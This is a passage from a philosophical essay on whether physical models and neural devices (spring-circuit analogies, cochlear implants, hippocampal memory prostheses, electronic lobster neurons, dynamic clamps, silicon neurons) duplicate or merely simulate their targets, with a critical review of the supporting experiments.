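*Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery*, by the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen (2016), gives a more precise account that groups systems by their dynamical symmetries. A dynamical symmetry is a change to a system that gives the same final result whether we make it before or after waiting. Jantzen uses bacteria as an example. If a colony grows exponentially, doubling it and then waiting an hour gives the same number of bacteria as waiting an hour and then doubling it. If food limits the colony to a million, doubling is no longer a symmetry, because a full colony doubled before the wait will shrink back to a million, while one doubled after the wait will have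 two million. A dynamical kind is a class of systems that share a set of symmetries and the way those symmetries combine, provided that some possible changes are not symmetries.

Doubling is also a symmetry of the spring and the circuit. Doubling the mass's position and velocity, or the circuit's charge and current, and then waiting gives the same result as waiting and then doubling. With the numbers used here, all the other symmetries also match if we pair position with charge and velocity with current. If the damping differed, some symmetries would differ, but both systems would still have doubling as a symmetry. Springs and circuits with any amount of damping therefore belong to one broad kind, and those with the same frequency and damping ratio also belong to a narrower one.

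An experimenter can use Jantzen's method without knowing the equation first, by running each system twice from different starting points and plotting the second run against the first. For a mass released from 10 centimeters and then from 20, the graph is a straight line, because the second position is always twice the first. If another system gives a curve, the two belong to different kinds. The test can show that two systems differ, but it can't prove that they share every symmetry, because there are infinitely many to check.

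The philosopher Robert Batterman has studied what physicists call universality, in which different materials behave alike. As a liquid and its vapor approach the critical temperature, above which they are no longer distinct, their densities converge. The difference in density shrinks roughly as the 0.33 power of the difference between the current and critical temperatures. The exponent is the same for many fluids with very different molecules, and for certain magnets, with magnetization in place of density. Physicists explain this by describing each system in larger and larger blocks and showing that most molecular details drop out of the description. Batterman argues that this kind of reasoning explains shared behavior by showing why the differences between systems don't matter. He has suggested that something similar could explain how physically different systems share a psychological state.

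A similar explanation, with simpler mathematics, applies to springs and circuits. Suppose the force of a real spring is 100x + 100x², where x is the stretch in meters. At 10 centimeters, the second term adds a tenth to the force, but at 1 centimeter it adds only a hundredth. Almost any smooth force that pulls a system back to rest is close to kx when the movement is small, which is why so many systems obey the equation even though they have no mechanism in common.

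### The case against

The same explanation implies that the match holds only within a range. Feynman notes that if we pull a spring hard enough, it breaks, and the force then follows a completely different rule. If the voltage across a capacitor is too high, its insulation breaks down and current jumps across. Many coils have an iron core that becomes magnetically saturated at high currents, which lowers their inductance. Knowing how springs break wouldn't let someone predict either of these electrical effects.

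Ordinary friction doesn't fit the shared equation even for small swings, because rubbing on a table produces a nearly constant force, not one that grows with speed. If a constant friction of half a newton replaced the damper in the example, the mass would return to 8 centimeters, then 6, then 4, losing the same distance in each cycle instead of the same fraction. Feynman says that engineers have to design mechanical friction carefully to make it proportional to speed, whereas a resistor easily provides the electrical equivalent.

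The equation also fails at different frequencies for mechanical and electrical systems. It treats each part as responding all at once, which works only if the part is much smaller than the wavelength of the waves passing through it. A common rule of thumb is less than a sixteenth. Vibrations travel through steel at about 6,000 meters per second, so a steel part 1 centimeter long meets this condition up to about 37,000 cycles per second. Electrical signals travel so much faster that a component of the same size meets it up to about a billion cycles per second.

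Jantzen answers these cases by including in his symmetries only changes that leave the causal connections within a system intact, so a snapped spring is no longer the same system. He also allows one system to behave as different kinds in different conditions, as when a smooth flow becomes turbulent. This is reasonable, since classifying water is still useful even though it can freeze. But it means that we can't predict when a system will leave the kind just from knowing that it belongs to it, and this is often what an engineer most wants to know.

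Causal accounts of natural kinds raise a deeper objection. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some underlying mechanism tends to keep those properties together. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that a disease's mechanism explains why its symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together. Doctors can therefore use what they learn from one patient to treat another. A spring pulls back because of forces between atoms in the metal, while a capacitor pushes charge back because like charges repel. The spring and the capacitor have the same role in the equation, but no common mechanism keeps their other properties together.

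Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, also bases kinds on causes, describing them as ordered hierarchies of properties linked by recurring causal processes. A supporter of dynamical kinds could reply that oscillators have a recurring causal pattern, in which displacement produces a force and the force changes the motion. This reply works only if we describe the pattern abstractly enough to cover both mechanical and electrical forces. Boyd's requirement has its own problem in physics, where isolated systems conserve both energy and momentum but it is hard to name a mechanism that keeps those two properties together.

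Members of a kind can have more in common than the feature we used to group them. Someone who recognizes copper by its color and weight can measure the melting point of one piece and expect the same from the next. Boyd and Boyd (2019), in *Natural Kinds and Ceteris Paribus Generalizations*, use chemical examples to argue that thinking of kinds only as the classes that appear in law-like generalizations is seriously incomplete. With damped oscillators, only what follows from the equation carries over from one to another, which excludes how the system wears out or what it costs to repair.

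Jantzen's method weakens this point a little, because we can discover that two systems have the same symmetries before we know their equation, and then use data from both to find it. This is a real discovery about the world, but it is about how the systems change over time. Damped oscillators are therefore a natural kind for someone studying motion and stability, though they have much less in common than samples of copper or cases of a disease. If a silicon neuron and a nerve cell were grouped only by how they change over time, we could expect them to fire alike but would have no reason yet to expect other similarities.

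### Bouncing, oscillating and resisting

The series circuit passes the governing-equations criterion on the strict reading, because its own charge oscillates as the position of the mass does. A digital computer that calculates the motion fails this criterion. The circuit fails the causal-powers criterion if the effects that count are mechanical, because it can't hold up a car, though it can help an engineer choose the car's springs.

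The physical-quantities criterion seems to give a clear answer too, provided it specifies quantities that are particular to the target. Position and force vary in the mechanical system, while charge and voltage vary in the circuit. Energy, however, varies in both by the same number of joules, and both produce heat. This isn't peculiar to the example, since Smith notes that both standard analogies preserve power. Almost every physical process involves energy, so if energy counted, nearly anything could meet the criterion.

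In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz suggests that physical models might be better understood as duplicates of their targets. This is true of a vortex in a chamber but, by Brinz's own definition, not of every physical model. Feynman's circuit is a physical model of a car's suspension, but it has neither the properties nor the processes that a mechanical model specifies. People would probably say that the circuit really oscillates but doesn't really bounce. This fits the definition, because the circuit duplicates oscillation and only simulates the motion of a mass on a spring.

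By contrast, when one end of the inerter is fixed to the ground, the other end resists acceleration just as a heavy object would. Smith calls this a "simulated mass" and suggests using it to test a support for a large building before the building is in place. Force and acceleration vary in the inerter as they would in the real mass, they obey the same equation, and the support receives the same push. The inerter therefore duplicates the building's resistance to acceleration by all three criteria, within its limits of travel. It doesn't duplicate the building's weight, so an engineer would need a heavier object to test the foundations.

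## Neural prostheses and electronic neurons wired into living tissue

An implanted pacemaker replaces a signal to a muscle. Other devices replace signals within the nervous system, and many contain a digital computer that controls an electrode. By itself, the computer would only simulate the missing cells, but the electrode makes living neurons fire. These devices therefore raise the question of whether a simulation becomes a duplicate when it is connected to the world.

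### Cochlear implants

The most widely used device of this kind is the cochlear implant, which more than a million deaf people have received. In a healthy ear, sound vibrates a membrane inside the cochlea, a coiled, fluid-filled tube. High notes move the membrane most near the tube's entrance, and low notes near its far end. About 3,500 inner hair cells along the membrane turn the movement into chemical signals, which excite some 30,000 fibers of the auditory nerve. The brain can therefore tell pitch partly by which fibers are firing. Many deaf people have lost their hair cells but still have much of the nerve.

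The implant replaces everything between the sound and the nerve:

1. A microphone near the ear turns the sound into a varying voltage.
2. A processor divides the signal into frequency bands, usually between 12 and 22, and measures how strong the sound is in each band from moment to moment.
3. The processor converts each strength into a size of electrical pulse, squeezing the huge range from a whisper to a shout into the much narrower range that the nerve tolerates.
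4. A coil sends these values by radio through the skin to a receiver under the scalp.
5. The receiver sends pulses to a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. High bands go to electrodes near the entrance and low bands to electrodes farther in.
6. The current makes nearby nerve fibers fire, and their spikes travel to the brain.

The vowel in "see," for example, has much of its energy around 300 and 2,300 cycles per second. When someone says it, the pulses grow stronger on an electrode deep in the cochlea and on another closer to the entrance.

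A couple of dozen electrodes are a crude substitute for 3,500 hair cells, especially because the fluid spreads the current and neighboring electrodes excite many of the same fibers. Many users' speech scores stop improving after about eight channels. But people can understand speech with very little detail. In 1995 Robert Shannon and his colleagues replaced the sound in each frequency band of recorded speech with noise that rose and fell in loudness the same way. Listeners with normal hearing understood simple sentences almost perfectly with only three or four bands.

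Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak typically recognize about a tenth of isolated words in a quiet room before getting a cochlear implant, and a little over half afterward. Individual scores range from almost none to almost all. Sentences are easier because context helps, but noisy rooms and music remain difficult.

People say that someone with a cochlear implant hears, not that she simulates hearing. But her living nerve and brain do most of what hearing requires, so we can't conclude much about the processor from this. It does suggest that a reproduction can leave out nearly all the detail of a body part and still support the real activity the part served.

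### A model between two parts of the hippocampus

A cochlear implant receives its input from the outside world, but a memory prosthesis receives signals from brain tissue and sends signals to other brain tissue, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out. It therefore has to turn one set of brain signals into another. Theodore Berger and Dong Song of the University of Southern California, Robert Hampson of Wake Forest University and their colleagues have spent many years developing one for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories. In the 1950s, surgeons removed the hippocampus of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He could still remember the distant past but could not retain anything new (Ballon, 2026, *From Alzheimer’s to PTSD*).

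Within the hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The prosthesis records spikes in CA3, calculates which spikes should follow in CA1, and sends pulses to electrodes there. Song's model does this separately for each CA1 neuron:

w = u + a + ε, and the neuron fires when w ≥ θ

Here u is the combined effect of recent spikes from CA3, a is the aftereffect of the neuron's own last spikes, ε is random noise, and θ is the threshold. Suppose that θ is 1 and that each CA3 spike adds 0.6 for the next few milliseconds. One spike is not enough to make the neuron fire. Two close together would add 1.2, but the model also adjusts for pairs, since their joint effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If the adjustment is −0.1, then ignoring noise, w reaches 1.1 and the neuron fires. If the neuron has just fired and a is −0.4, w is 0.7 and the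 neuron does not fire.

The researchers set the sizes of these effects by fitting the model to recordings from both regions. The equation describes how spikes in one region depend on spikes in the other, with no terms for the ions, membranes or transmitters in between.

Berger's team tested the idea on rats that had to press one lever, wait, and then press the other. In a 2011 study, a drug disrupted signals in the hippocampus and the rats began to make mistakes. Their performance improved when the researchers stimulated CA1 with the patterns that the model associated with correct choices. The team later used the same setup in macaques. *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* describes sending 20-microampere pulses to CA1 while the animals viewed the item they had to remember. The stimulation improved their performance on the harder trials.

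*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that patterns of pulses derived from one rat's brain improved the memory of other rats. Two rats don't have the same neurons next to the same electrodes, so the benefit can't have depended on reproducing exactly what each cell would have done.

### Memory tests in patients

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported the first human test in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. The volunteers had epilepsy, and surgeons had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The volunteers saw an image, waited, and then picked it out from several others. Stimulation based on the model improved short-term memory by 37 percent and longer retention by 35 percent. In later papers, the team expresses such gains relative to the score without stimulation, so a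 rise from 60 to 81 percent correct would count as a 35 percent gain.

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analyzed 25 patients from the same pool. At least 15 minutes after the main task, the patients rated how familiar various images looked. The researchers had used the original model for some patients, a newer one based on image categories for others, and both for a few. Combining the models gives these average scores:

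| Patients | Pattern from the model | No stimulation | Random or mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury (11) | 81.1% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Milder or repeated head injuries (7) | 75.4% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury (7) | 80.5% | 70.6% | 60.2% |

The last column makes it unlikely that just any electric current would have helped. The paper concludes that patients with head injuries benefited more, but these averages don't clearly show that, since every group gained about 10 percentage points. The researchers left out images of buildings because the patterns for that category always made memory worse. They suspected that the category was too loosely defined, but leaving it out still makes the newer model look more reliable than it was.

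Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested that model more fully in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. For each of 14 patients, they calculated one fixed four-second pattern per image category, such as animals or tools, and sent it when an image from that category appeared. In 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in nine and got worse in five. With patterns from the wrong category, it improved in seven and got worse in nine. Among patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one with the right category and equaled them with the wrong one.

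These results are weak evidence for either success or failure. Each patient had only about seven trials per category with the matching pattern, and the researchers put the statistical power at roughly 10 percent, compared with the usual target of 80 percent. A study with so little power will miss most real effects. Some of the 14 significant results may also be luck, since 67 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level would produce about three by chance.

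More recent work has concentrated on reading activity in the hippocampus. She, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, recorded an average of 30 neurons in each of 24 patients and used the spikes to work out which category of image a patient was memorizing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 across categories. CA3 and CA1 contained similar information about the categories, which fits with the strong connections from one to the other. The team did not stimulate the patients' brains in this study.

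According to Ballon, Song now wants to record people's brains during everyday life, find the pattern for a particular kind of event, and then produce that pattern in someone who has not experienced the event. If that person remembers the event, Song would take this as conclusive evidence that the pattern causes the memory. The experimenters would still have to rule out suggestion, since people sometimes "remember" things because someone asked about them. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers have drawn overly general conclusions from small groups, and report that the first human trial had eight patients. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory."

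None of the human studies replaced a damaged region. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines a hippocampal prosthesis as a system that bypasses damaged tissue, but these patients still had working cells in CA1, and the electrodes stimulated the same places the researchers had recorded from, so the device added to an existing pathway. The stimulation was also very coarse, with at most 16 channels in the 2024 study for a region of many millions of neurons.

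### An electronic neuron in a lobster

Researchers have come closer to replacing individual cells in crustaceans. A lobster's stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves food onward after the stomach's teeth chew it. *A small systems approach to motor pattern generation* explains that a pacemaker neuron that oscillates by itself drives this rhythm.

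A team at the University of California, San Diego, studied these neurons in isolation and found that their complicated voltage patterns depend on surprisingly few variables. The American Physical Society gives the usual number as three or four. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, describe an analog circuit based on this finding. Its main equation is:

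dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

The variable x stands for the membrane potential, y for fast currents, z for slow ones, and I for current from outside. The other letters are constants. The variables y and z each have their own equation, as does a fourth variable, which changes even more slowly and represents processes such as the movement of calcium within the cell. The squared and cubed terms replace a detailed description of ion channels. The team chose these terms to fit the measured relation between current and voltage, then built a circuit in which real voltages follow the equations.

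Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, connected such a circuit to living lobster neurons. According to UC San Diego's announcement of the work (1999), the researchers removed crucial neurons, which left the rest of the network oscillating abnormally. When they added the electronic neuron, the whole network returned to its normal rhythm. Henry Abarbanel, one of the researchers, said they had created lobster "epilepsy" and then cured it.

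If a pacemaker neuron drives the rhythm, a timer that sent pulses at the right intervals could perhaps have driven it too, as an implanted pacemaker drives a heart. Unlike such a timer, the electronic neuron both sent and received signals. In the kind of electrical synapse the team built, the difference between the two cells' voltages determines a current that enters one cell and leaves the other, so each cell changes the other's timing.

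This exchange can produce order that neither cell has alone. The electronic neuron and the lobster neuron each fire in irregular bursts when isolated. Pinto and colleagues connected two electronic neurons and gradually strengthened the link. Over a middle range of strengths, the bursts became regular and synchronized. At higher strengths, they stayed synchronized but became irregular again. The pattern agreed well with the team's earlier experiments on pairs of living neurons, although those experiments had tested far fewer strengths.

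Experiments with other animals also suggest that the combined system produces the rhythm. *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system interconnecting an olivary neuron* describes four electronic units that each produced only a fading oscillation when triggered. Together they could keep oscillating after one pulse, and they could also do so when connected to a living neuron in a brain slice. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected an analog chip to the spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish. With signals going both ways, the two settled into a stable, lasting rhythm.

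Living neurons differ in the size and shape of their spikes, even within one ganglion, so the team working with lobster neurons added an amplifier that let them adjust each electronic neuron's output to resemble that of its living partners. The close match is therefore partly due to tuning by researchers who knew what the output had to resemble.

### The dynamic clamp

A computer can replace a single type of ion channel instead of a whole cell. In the dynamic clamp technique, an electrode measures the voltage of a living neuron, a computer calculates the current that the missing channels would have carried, and an amplifier injects that current into the cell. The cycle repeats with the new voltage many thousands of times per second. According to grant records on Grantome, the technique comes from a 1993 paper by Sharp and colleagues. A year earlier, Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues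 had used a digital processor in a similar way to connect simulated neurons to a living network (*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, 1992).

For a potassium channel, the calculation could be:

I = gn(V − E), with dn/dt = (n∞ − n)/τ

I is the current flowing out of the cell, and V is the membrane potential. E is the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing, g is the conductance when every channel is open, and n is the fraction that are open. That fraction moves toward n∞, which depends on the voltage, at a pace set by τ. If g is 50 nanosiemens, V is −40 millivolts, E is −80 and n is 0.2, the current is 50 × 0.2 × 40, or 400 picoamperes. If n∞ is 0.8 and τ is 5 milliseconds, then after a step of 0.05 milliseconds n is 0.206, and at the same voltage the computer raises the current to 412 picoamperes.

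The repeated measurement is essential. As the cell's voltage falls toward −80 millivolts, the real potassium current and the calculated one both shrink toward zero. If the amplifier kept injecting 400 picoamperes, it could push the voltage far below any level that potassium channels could produce, and might harm the cell.

The current from the amplifier is as real as the current through a channel and changes the cell's voltage in the same way, but different ions may carry it. When a potassium channel opens, potassium leaves the cell. An amplifier imitating this through an electrode full of potassium chloride may instead push chloride into the cell, which has the same effect on the voltage. This difference often matters little for potassium but can matter a great deal for calcium, because calcium that enters a neuron also triggers chemical reactions, including the release of neurotransmitter.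 A clamp that imitates a calcium channel supplies the charge without the calcium, so those reactions don't follow.

Pinto and colleagues used the same technique for synapses. Their program measured the sending cell's voltage, calculated how active the synapse should be, and injected a current into the receiving cell that depended on that cell's own voltage. They had also built these synapses as analog circuits, and the two versions gave identical results. Changing a synapse's speed meant replacing a capacitor in the circuit but only changing a number in the program.

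### What the connection changes

A dynamic clamp contains a simulation, since the fraction of open channels exists only as a coded number. Yet the connected neuron's voltage really changes. One could conclude that the calculation itself duplicates the channels.

But suppose a technician records the measured voltages for a minute, then feeds the recording back into the same computer with the output cable unplugged. The processor goes through the same states, but no current reaches any cell. If the calculation was a duplicate the first time because of what happened inside it, it must also be one the second time, so connecting it made no difference to whether it was a duplicate. A defender could answer that what a thing does often depends on where it is, as a steering wheel steers only when it is part of a car. But a steering wheel doesn't travel by itself, and similarly, the computer, amplifier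 and electrode together pass current into the neuron.

The whole device is more plausibly the duplicate. Under the definition in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, whether it is one depends on the model. If the model specifies only how much current flows at each voltage, the clamp has the right properties, and its current depends on the voltage in the right way. But a normal model of a channel also includes ions flowing through a pore because of their concentrations and the voltage. In the clamp, a powered amplifier drives the current, so the device fails Brinz's condition on causal processes. It duplicates the channels' electrical effect on the cell but only simulates how the channels produce it.

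A skeptic may object that the experiments show only matched inputs and outputs. The memory studies partly support this objection. A fixed pattern for "animal" is like a recording, since it stays the same whatever the CA3 neurons do while it is playing. Roeder and colleagues write that the original model, by contrast, calculated new patterns live during each session, although the 2022 paper describes a preprogrammed script that emulated both models. A device that responds correctly to whatever the cells do is more like the missing tissue than one that repeats a successful response. Chalmers similarly required each state to cause the right next state even in situations that never come up.

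But two devices can respond correctly to every input and still differ inside, and the difference grows with the amount of tissue they replace. Suppose ten neurons each send signals to the other nine, which makes 90 connections. If engineers replace five neurons with five separate electronic ones, all 90 connections still carry physical signals between separate units. If a single computer replaces the same five, the 20 connections among them become changes to numbers in its memory, and only the other 70 remain as they were. The living neurons may receive identical signals in both cases. As with simulated neural networks, Chalmers could accept the coded connections, but Brinz could not.

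### Searle at the controls

The philosopher David Cole imagined an artificial neuron that interacts normally with its neighbors but is controlled by a person outside the body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a man named Otto has a disease that disables one of his neurons, and surgeons install a tiny artificial neuron, a "synron," beside it. When neighboring cells stimulate the synron, a light goes on in the Chinese room, where Searle consults a program and adjusts some valves and switches. A radio signal then makes the synron release neurotransmitter, as the old neuron would have. Neither Otto nor Searle knows about the arrangement.

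Cole's example is a reply to one of Searle's, in which a man operates water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese. Those pipes were not attached to anyone, but in Otto's case similar equipment is part of a working brain, and it seems just as obvious that Otto still understands what people say to him. This doesn't show that Searle's pipes understand anything, because Otto has billions of other neurons and would probably understand just as well with one fewer.

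The synron duplicates the transmission of a signal to the next cell, because real transmitter crosses a real gap, but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires, since that happens in a room across town. As with the students who lit candles on the chessboard, the right event follows each time only because Searle looks up a rule and carries it out.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended computational theories of the mind, argued that an arrangement like this doesn't run the brain's program. In his later view, a symbol has to be the immediate cause of its effect, with no person in between. Searle called this a desperate move, since the man in the room is following the program's steps exactly. Fodor's rule would exclude the synron, but its implications for the dynamic clamp are less clear, because a processor also comes between each number and its effect, although it has no intentions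 and can't decide to stop.

Searle would also be too slow. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and no one could read an instruction and turn a valve in that time. If he took even one second, the transmitter would reach Otto's other neurons far too late. A computer could be fast enough, so this objection applies to Searle as an operator and not to remote control in general.

### What the devices leave out

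Cole's synron releases neurotransmitter, but most real devices only deliver current, which can make a living neuron release its own transmitter. Brinz describes an experiment that comes closer to a chemical synapse. Keene and colleagues (2020) joined an organic electronic device directly to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. The device took the place of the receiving cell, so it responded to a transmitter but did not have to make one.

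Neurons also grow new branches, make and break synapses, and repair their own membranes. They use oxygen and sugar to run the pumps that keep sodium and potassium apart, and they stop working within minutes if the blood supply fails. An electronic neuron needs only a power source. Some of these differences affect the surrounding tissue. In the ear, hair cells and the cells around them produce substances that help keep the auditory nerve alive, and in animals the nerve gradually degenerates after the hair cells die. A cochlear implant sends signals to the nerve but doesn't make these substances, much as an artificial heart pumps blood without making hormones.

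The table applies the three criteria to the devices as wholes, including their electrodes.

| | Physical quantities | Governing equations | Causal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | current, but no transmitter | no, it calculates the strength of each band in code | makes nerve fibers fire |
| Memory prosthesis | current, but no transmitter | no, its model of spikes runs in code | makes CA1 neurons fire and sometimes improves memory |
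| Electronic lobster neuron | voltage and current, but no calcium | yes, at the coarse level of four variables | restores the network's rhythm |
| Dynamic clamp | current, but not always the right ions | yes for the current, no for the fraction of open channels | changes the cell's voltage as channels would |

The governing-equations criterion gives the most unusual result for the clamp. On the strict reading, the stored numbers still fail, but the current leaving the amplifier obeys the equation for a channel's current, except that it changes in tiny steps. Adding an electrode therefore lets the device meet the criterion for the quantities at its boundary, though the quantities inside are still codes.

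The causal-powers criterion ignores internal workings, so it classifies Pinto's analog and software synapses the same way. The strict reading of the governing-equations criterion separates them, because the synapse's activity is a real voltage in the analog version and a coded number in the software version. The two versions produced identical results in the cells they connected, so recordings from those cells could not show which criterion is right.

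## Analog silicon neurons

The electronic neuron that restored a lobster's stomach rhythm has no parts that correspond to ion channels. Other engineers build a separate circuit for each type of channel, so their silicon neurons model a nerve cell in more detail.

### The membrane equation

A nerve cell's membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, so its voltage changes only as fast as charge arrives or leaves. The capacitance times the rate of change of the voltage equals the sum of the currents:

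C dV/dt = I_Na + I_K + I_leak + I

V is the membrane potential, C is the capacitance, and I is the current from synapses or an experimenter's electrode. Currents count as positive if they make the inside of the cell more positive. In a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a net current of 100 picoamperes raises the voltage by 1 millivolt per millisecond. A spike can rise by 100 millivolts in a millisecond, which takes 10,000 picoamperes.

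In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the sodium and potassium currents, based on experiments with the giant nerve fiber of the squid:

I_Na = g_Na m³h (E_Na − V)

I_K = g_K n⁴ (E_K − V)

As in the dynamic clamp, g is the conductance with every channel open and E is the voltage at which the ion would stop flowing, about +45 millivolts for sodium and −90 for potassium. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe gates in the channels. A sodium channel conducts only if three activation gates and one inactivation gate are all open. If each activation gate has a 0.9 probability of being open and the inactivation gate has a 0.5 probability, then 0.9³ × 0.5, or 36 percent, of the channels conduct. Each kind of gate has its own differential equation. When the voltage rises, m rises almost at once, so sodium starts the spike. Potassium then ends it, because h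 falls and n rises more slowly.

Neurons in the brains of mammals have several other currents, in proportions that vary from one type of cell to another:

| Current | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Transient sodium | starts the spike, then shuts off |
| Persistent sodium | gives a small, lasting push that helps the cell fire in bursts |
| Delayed potassium | ends the spike |
| A-type potassium | helps to bring the voltage down, then shuts off |
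| M-type potassium | builds up slowly and makes a steadily stimulated cell fire less often |
| Calcium | raises the voltage and triggers chemical reactions in the cell |
| Calcium-activated potassium | slows firing as calcium accumulates |
| Leak | pulls the voltage back toward rest |

### The silicon neuron of 1991

Mahowald and Douglas (1991), in *A silicon neuron*, presented an analog chip that reproduced the ion currents behind a nerve cell's spikes in real time. A patent by Douglas and Mahowald, *Silicon neuron*, explains what each block of the circuit stands for:

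- A capacitor stands for the membrane.
- An amplifier that behaves like a resistor stands for the leak.
- A transistor between the capacitor and a fixed voltage stands for all the channels that carry one ion. The fixed voltage plays the part of E.
- A pair of transistors shares out a limited current, and its output rises along an S-shaped curve as the voltage passes a threshold. This output stands for the fraction of channels that are open.
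- A filter delays the voltage before it reaches the pair, because channels take time to respond.
- A second, leaky capacitor stands for the calcium inside the cell. Each spike adds a little charge to it, and its voltage controls the potassium current that slows firing.

When enough current charges the membrane capacitor, the sodium transistor turns on and pulls the voltage up. A delayed copy of the voltage then turns off the sodium transistor and turns on the potassium transistor, which pulls the voltage back down.

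The inventors compared the chip with a neuron from a cat's visual cortex. Both fired a series of spikes in response to a steady current, and fired more slowly as the current continued. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reprints the recordings from the 1991 paper side by side. The spikes look much alike, but the scale bar stands for 1 volt on the chip's recording and 100 millivolts on the cell's. According to the patent, the chip's voltage moves between 1.5 and 3 volts, while a cell's stays between about −100 and +50 millivolts.

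The chip needs a voltage range ten times as large as a neuron's because its transistors respond less steeply to voltage than ion channels do. The current through a transistor grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, for roughly every 40 millivolts on its gate. An ion channel opens when several charges in its protein move together, so the number of open channels can grow by the same factor with a change of only about 4 millivolts. Those 40 millivolts are the same share of the chip's 1,500-millivolt range as 4 millivolts are of the neuron's 150-millivolt range.

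Mahowald and Douglas wrote that the physics of conduction is similar in silicon and in membranes. In *A 4-fJ/Spike Artificial Neuron in 65 nm CMOS Technology*, Sourikopoulos, Hedayat and colleagues (2017) also point out that current depends exponentially on voltage in both, but they say the physical origins of this dependence are very different. Both descriptions have some truth. In each case, voltage lowers an energy barrier, and random thermal motion determines how many charges cross it. But the charges that cross the barrier in a transistor are the electrons that make up the current, while those in an ion channel belong to a protein that changes shape and lets ions through.

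### Copying particular cells

Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to match individual living cells. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain, taken from the hippocampus and a part of the brainstem that controls breathing. They gave each neuron 60 patterns of current over ten minutes. The patterns mixed sudden steps with chaotic fluctuations so that both fast and slow ion channels would respond.

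The researchers derived equations for their circuit from the physics of its transistors. A computer then searched for the settings that made the equations best reproduce about one second of a cell's voltage. The researchers tested whether the equations, with these settings, could predict how the cell would respond to further currents.

To check that the equations described real hardware, the researchers used a chip with only sodium, potassium and leak currents. They gave the search program a recording of the chip's voltage and compared its estimates with the settings they had chosen. The program found the exact speed of sodium activation, but it estimated the activation threshold at 1.01 volts instead of 0.9 and the maximum sodium current at nearly twice the true value. With these estimates, the equations still predicted the chip's voltage very well, so a close match in voltage doesn't guarantee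 that the individual currents match.

The predicted voltage agreed with recordings from the living cells by 94 to 97 percent. The timing of individual spikes matched much less closely. On a scale where 0 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect agreement, two tests of a hippocampal neuron gave 29 and 43 percent, and two tests of a respiratory neuron gave 71 and 56 percent.

The two sets of figures differ so much because spikes are brief. The first score is 1 minus the root-mean-square error, measured as a fraction of the full voltage range. Suppose a cell fires five spikes in a second, each a full-height pulse lasting a millisecond, and a model misses all five but is otherwise perfect. Its error is 1 for 0.005 of the time and zero for the rest, so it scores 1 − √0.005, or about 93 percent. A model can therefore have a voltage score in the nineties and still make serious mistakes about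 when a cell fires, which matters because other neurons respond mainly to the cell's spikes. But noise makes a living neuron fire at slightly different times even when it receives the same current twice, so a fair test would compare the model's timing score with how closely the cell's own responses match across repeated trials.

The paper describes silicon devices with six currents, but the researchers made their predictions for the living cells by solving the circuit's equations in Python on a digital computer. They relied on the tests of the simpler chip to argue that hardware with the same settings would behave the same way. Strictly speaking, then, the well-known match is between a rat neuron and a digital simulation of a silicon neuron.

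The respiratory version of the circuit uses 139 nanowatts when it fires 240 times a second, or 579 picojoules per spike. By the paper's estimate, an equivalent digital system would need a billion times as much power. Sourikopoulos and colleagues cite estimates that a living neuron uses about 10 picojoules per spike, and their own circuit uses less than 0.1 picojoules.

According to Medical Xpress (2020), the project behind the 2019 study planned to connect such circuits into small rhythm-making networks that would control heart rate and coordinate the heart's chambers. The breath-linked pacemakers that the same physicist, Alain Nogaret, helped develop are one result of this work.

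### Changing the scale

The tenfold difference in voltage between a chip and a cell can disappear if we measure each one in its own units. The equation from Izhikevich and Edelman's brain model is convenient for showing this. Without its slow currents, it reads:

C dv/dt = k(v − R)(v − T) + I

Let D be the gap between the resting potential R and the threshold T, and let x be (v − R)/D, so that x is 0 at rest and 1 at threshold. If s is time measured in units of C/(kD), then dividing the equation by kD² gives:

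dx/ds = x(x − 1) + i, with i = I/(kD²)

The capacitance no longer appears, and neither do any volts. Here are a nerve cell and two possible chips:

| | Nerve cell | Slow chip | Fast chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance C | 100 pF | 1 pF | 0.01 pF |
| Rest to threshold, D | 20 mV | 200 mV | 200 mV |
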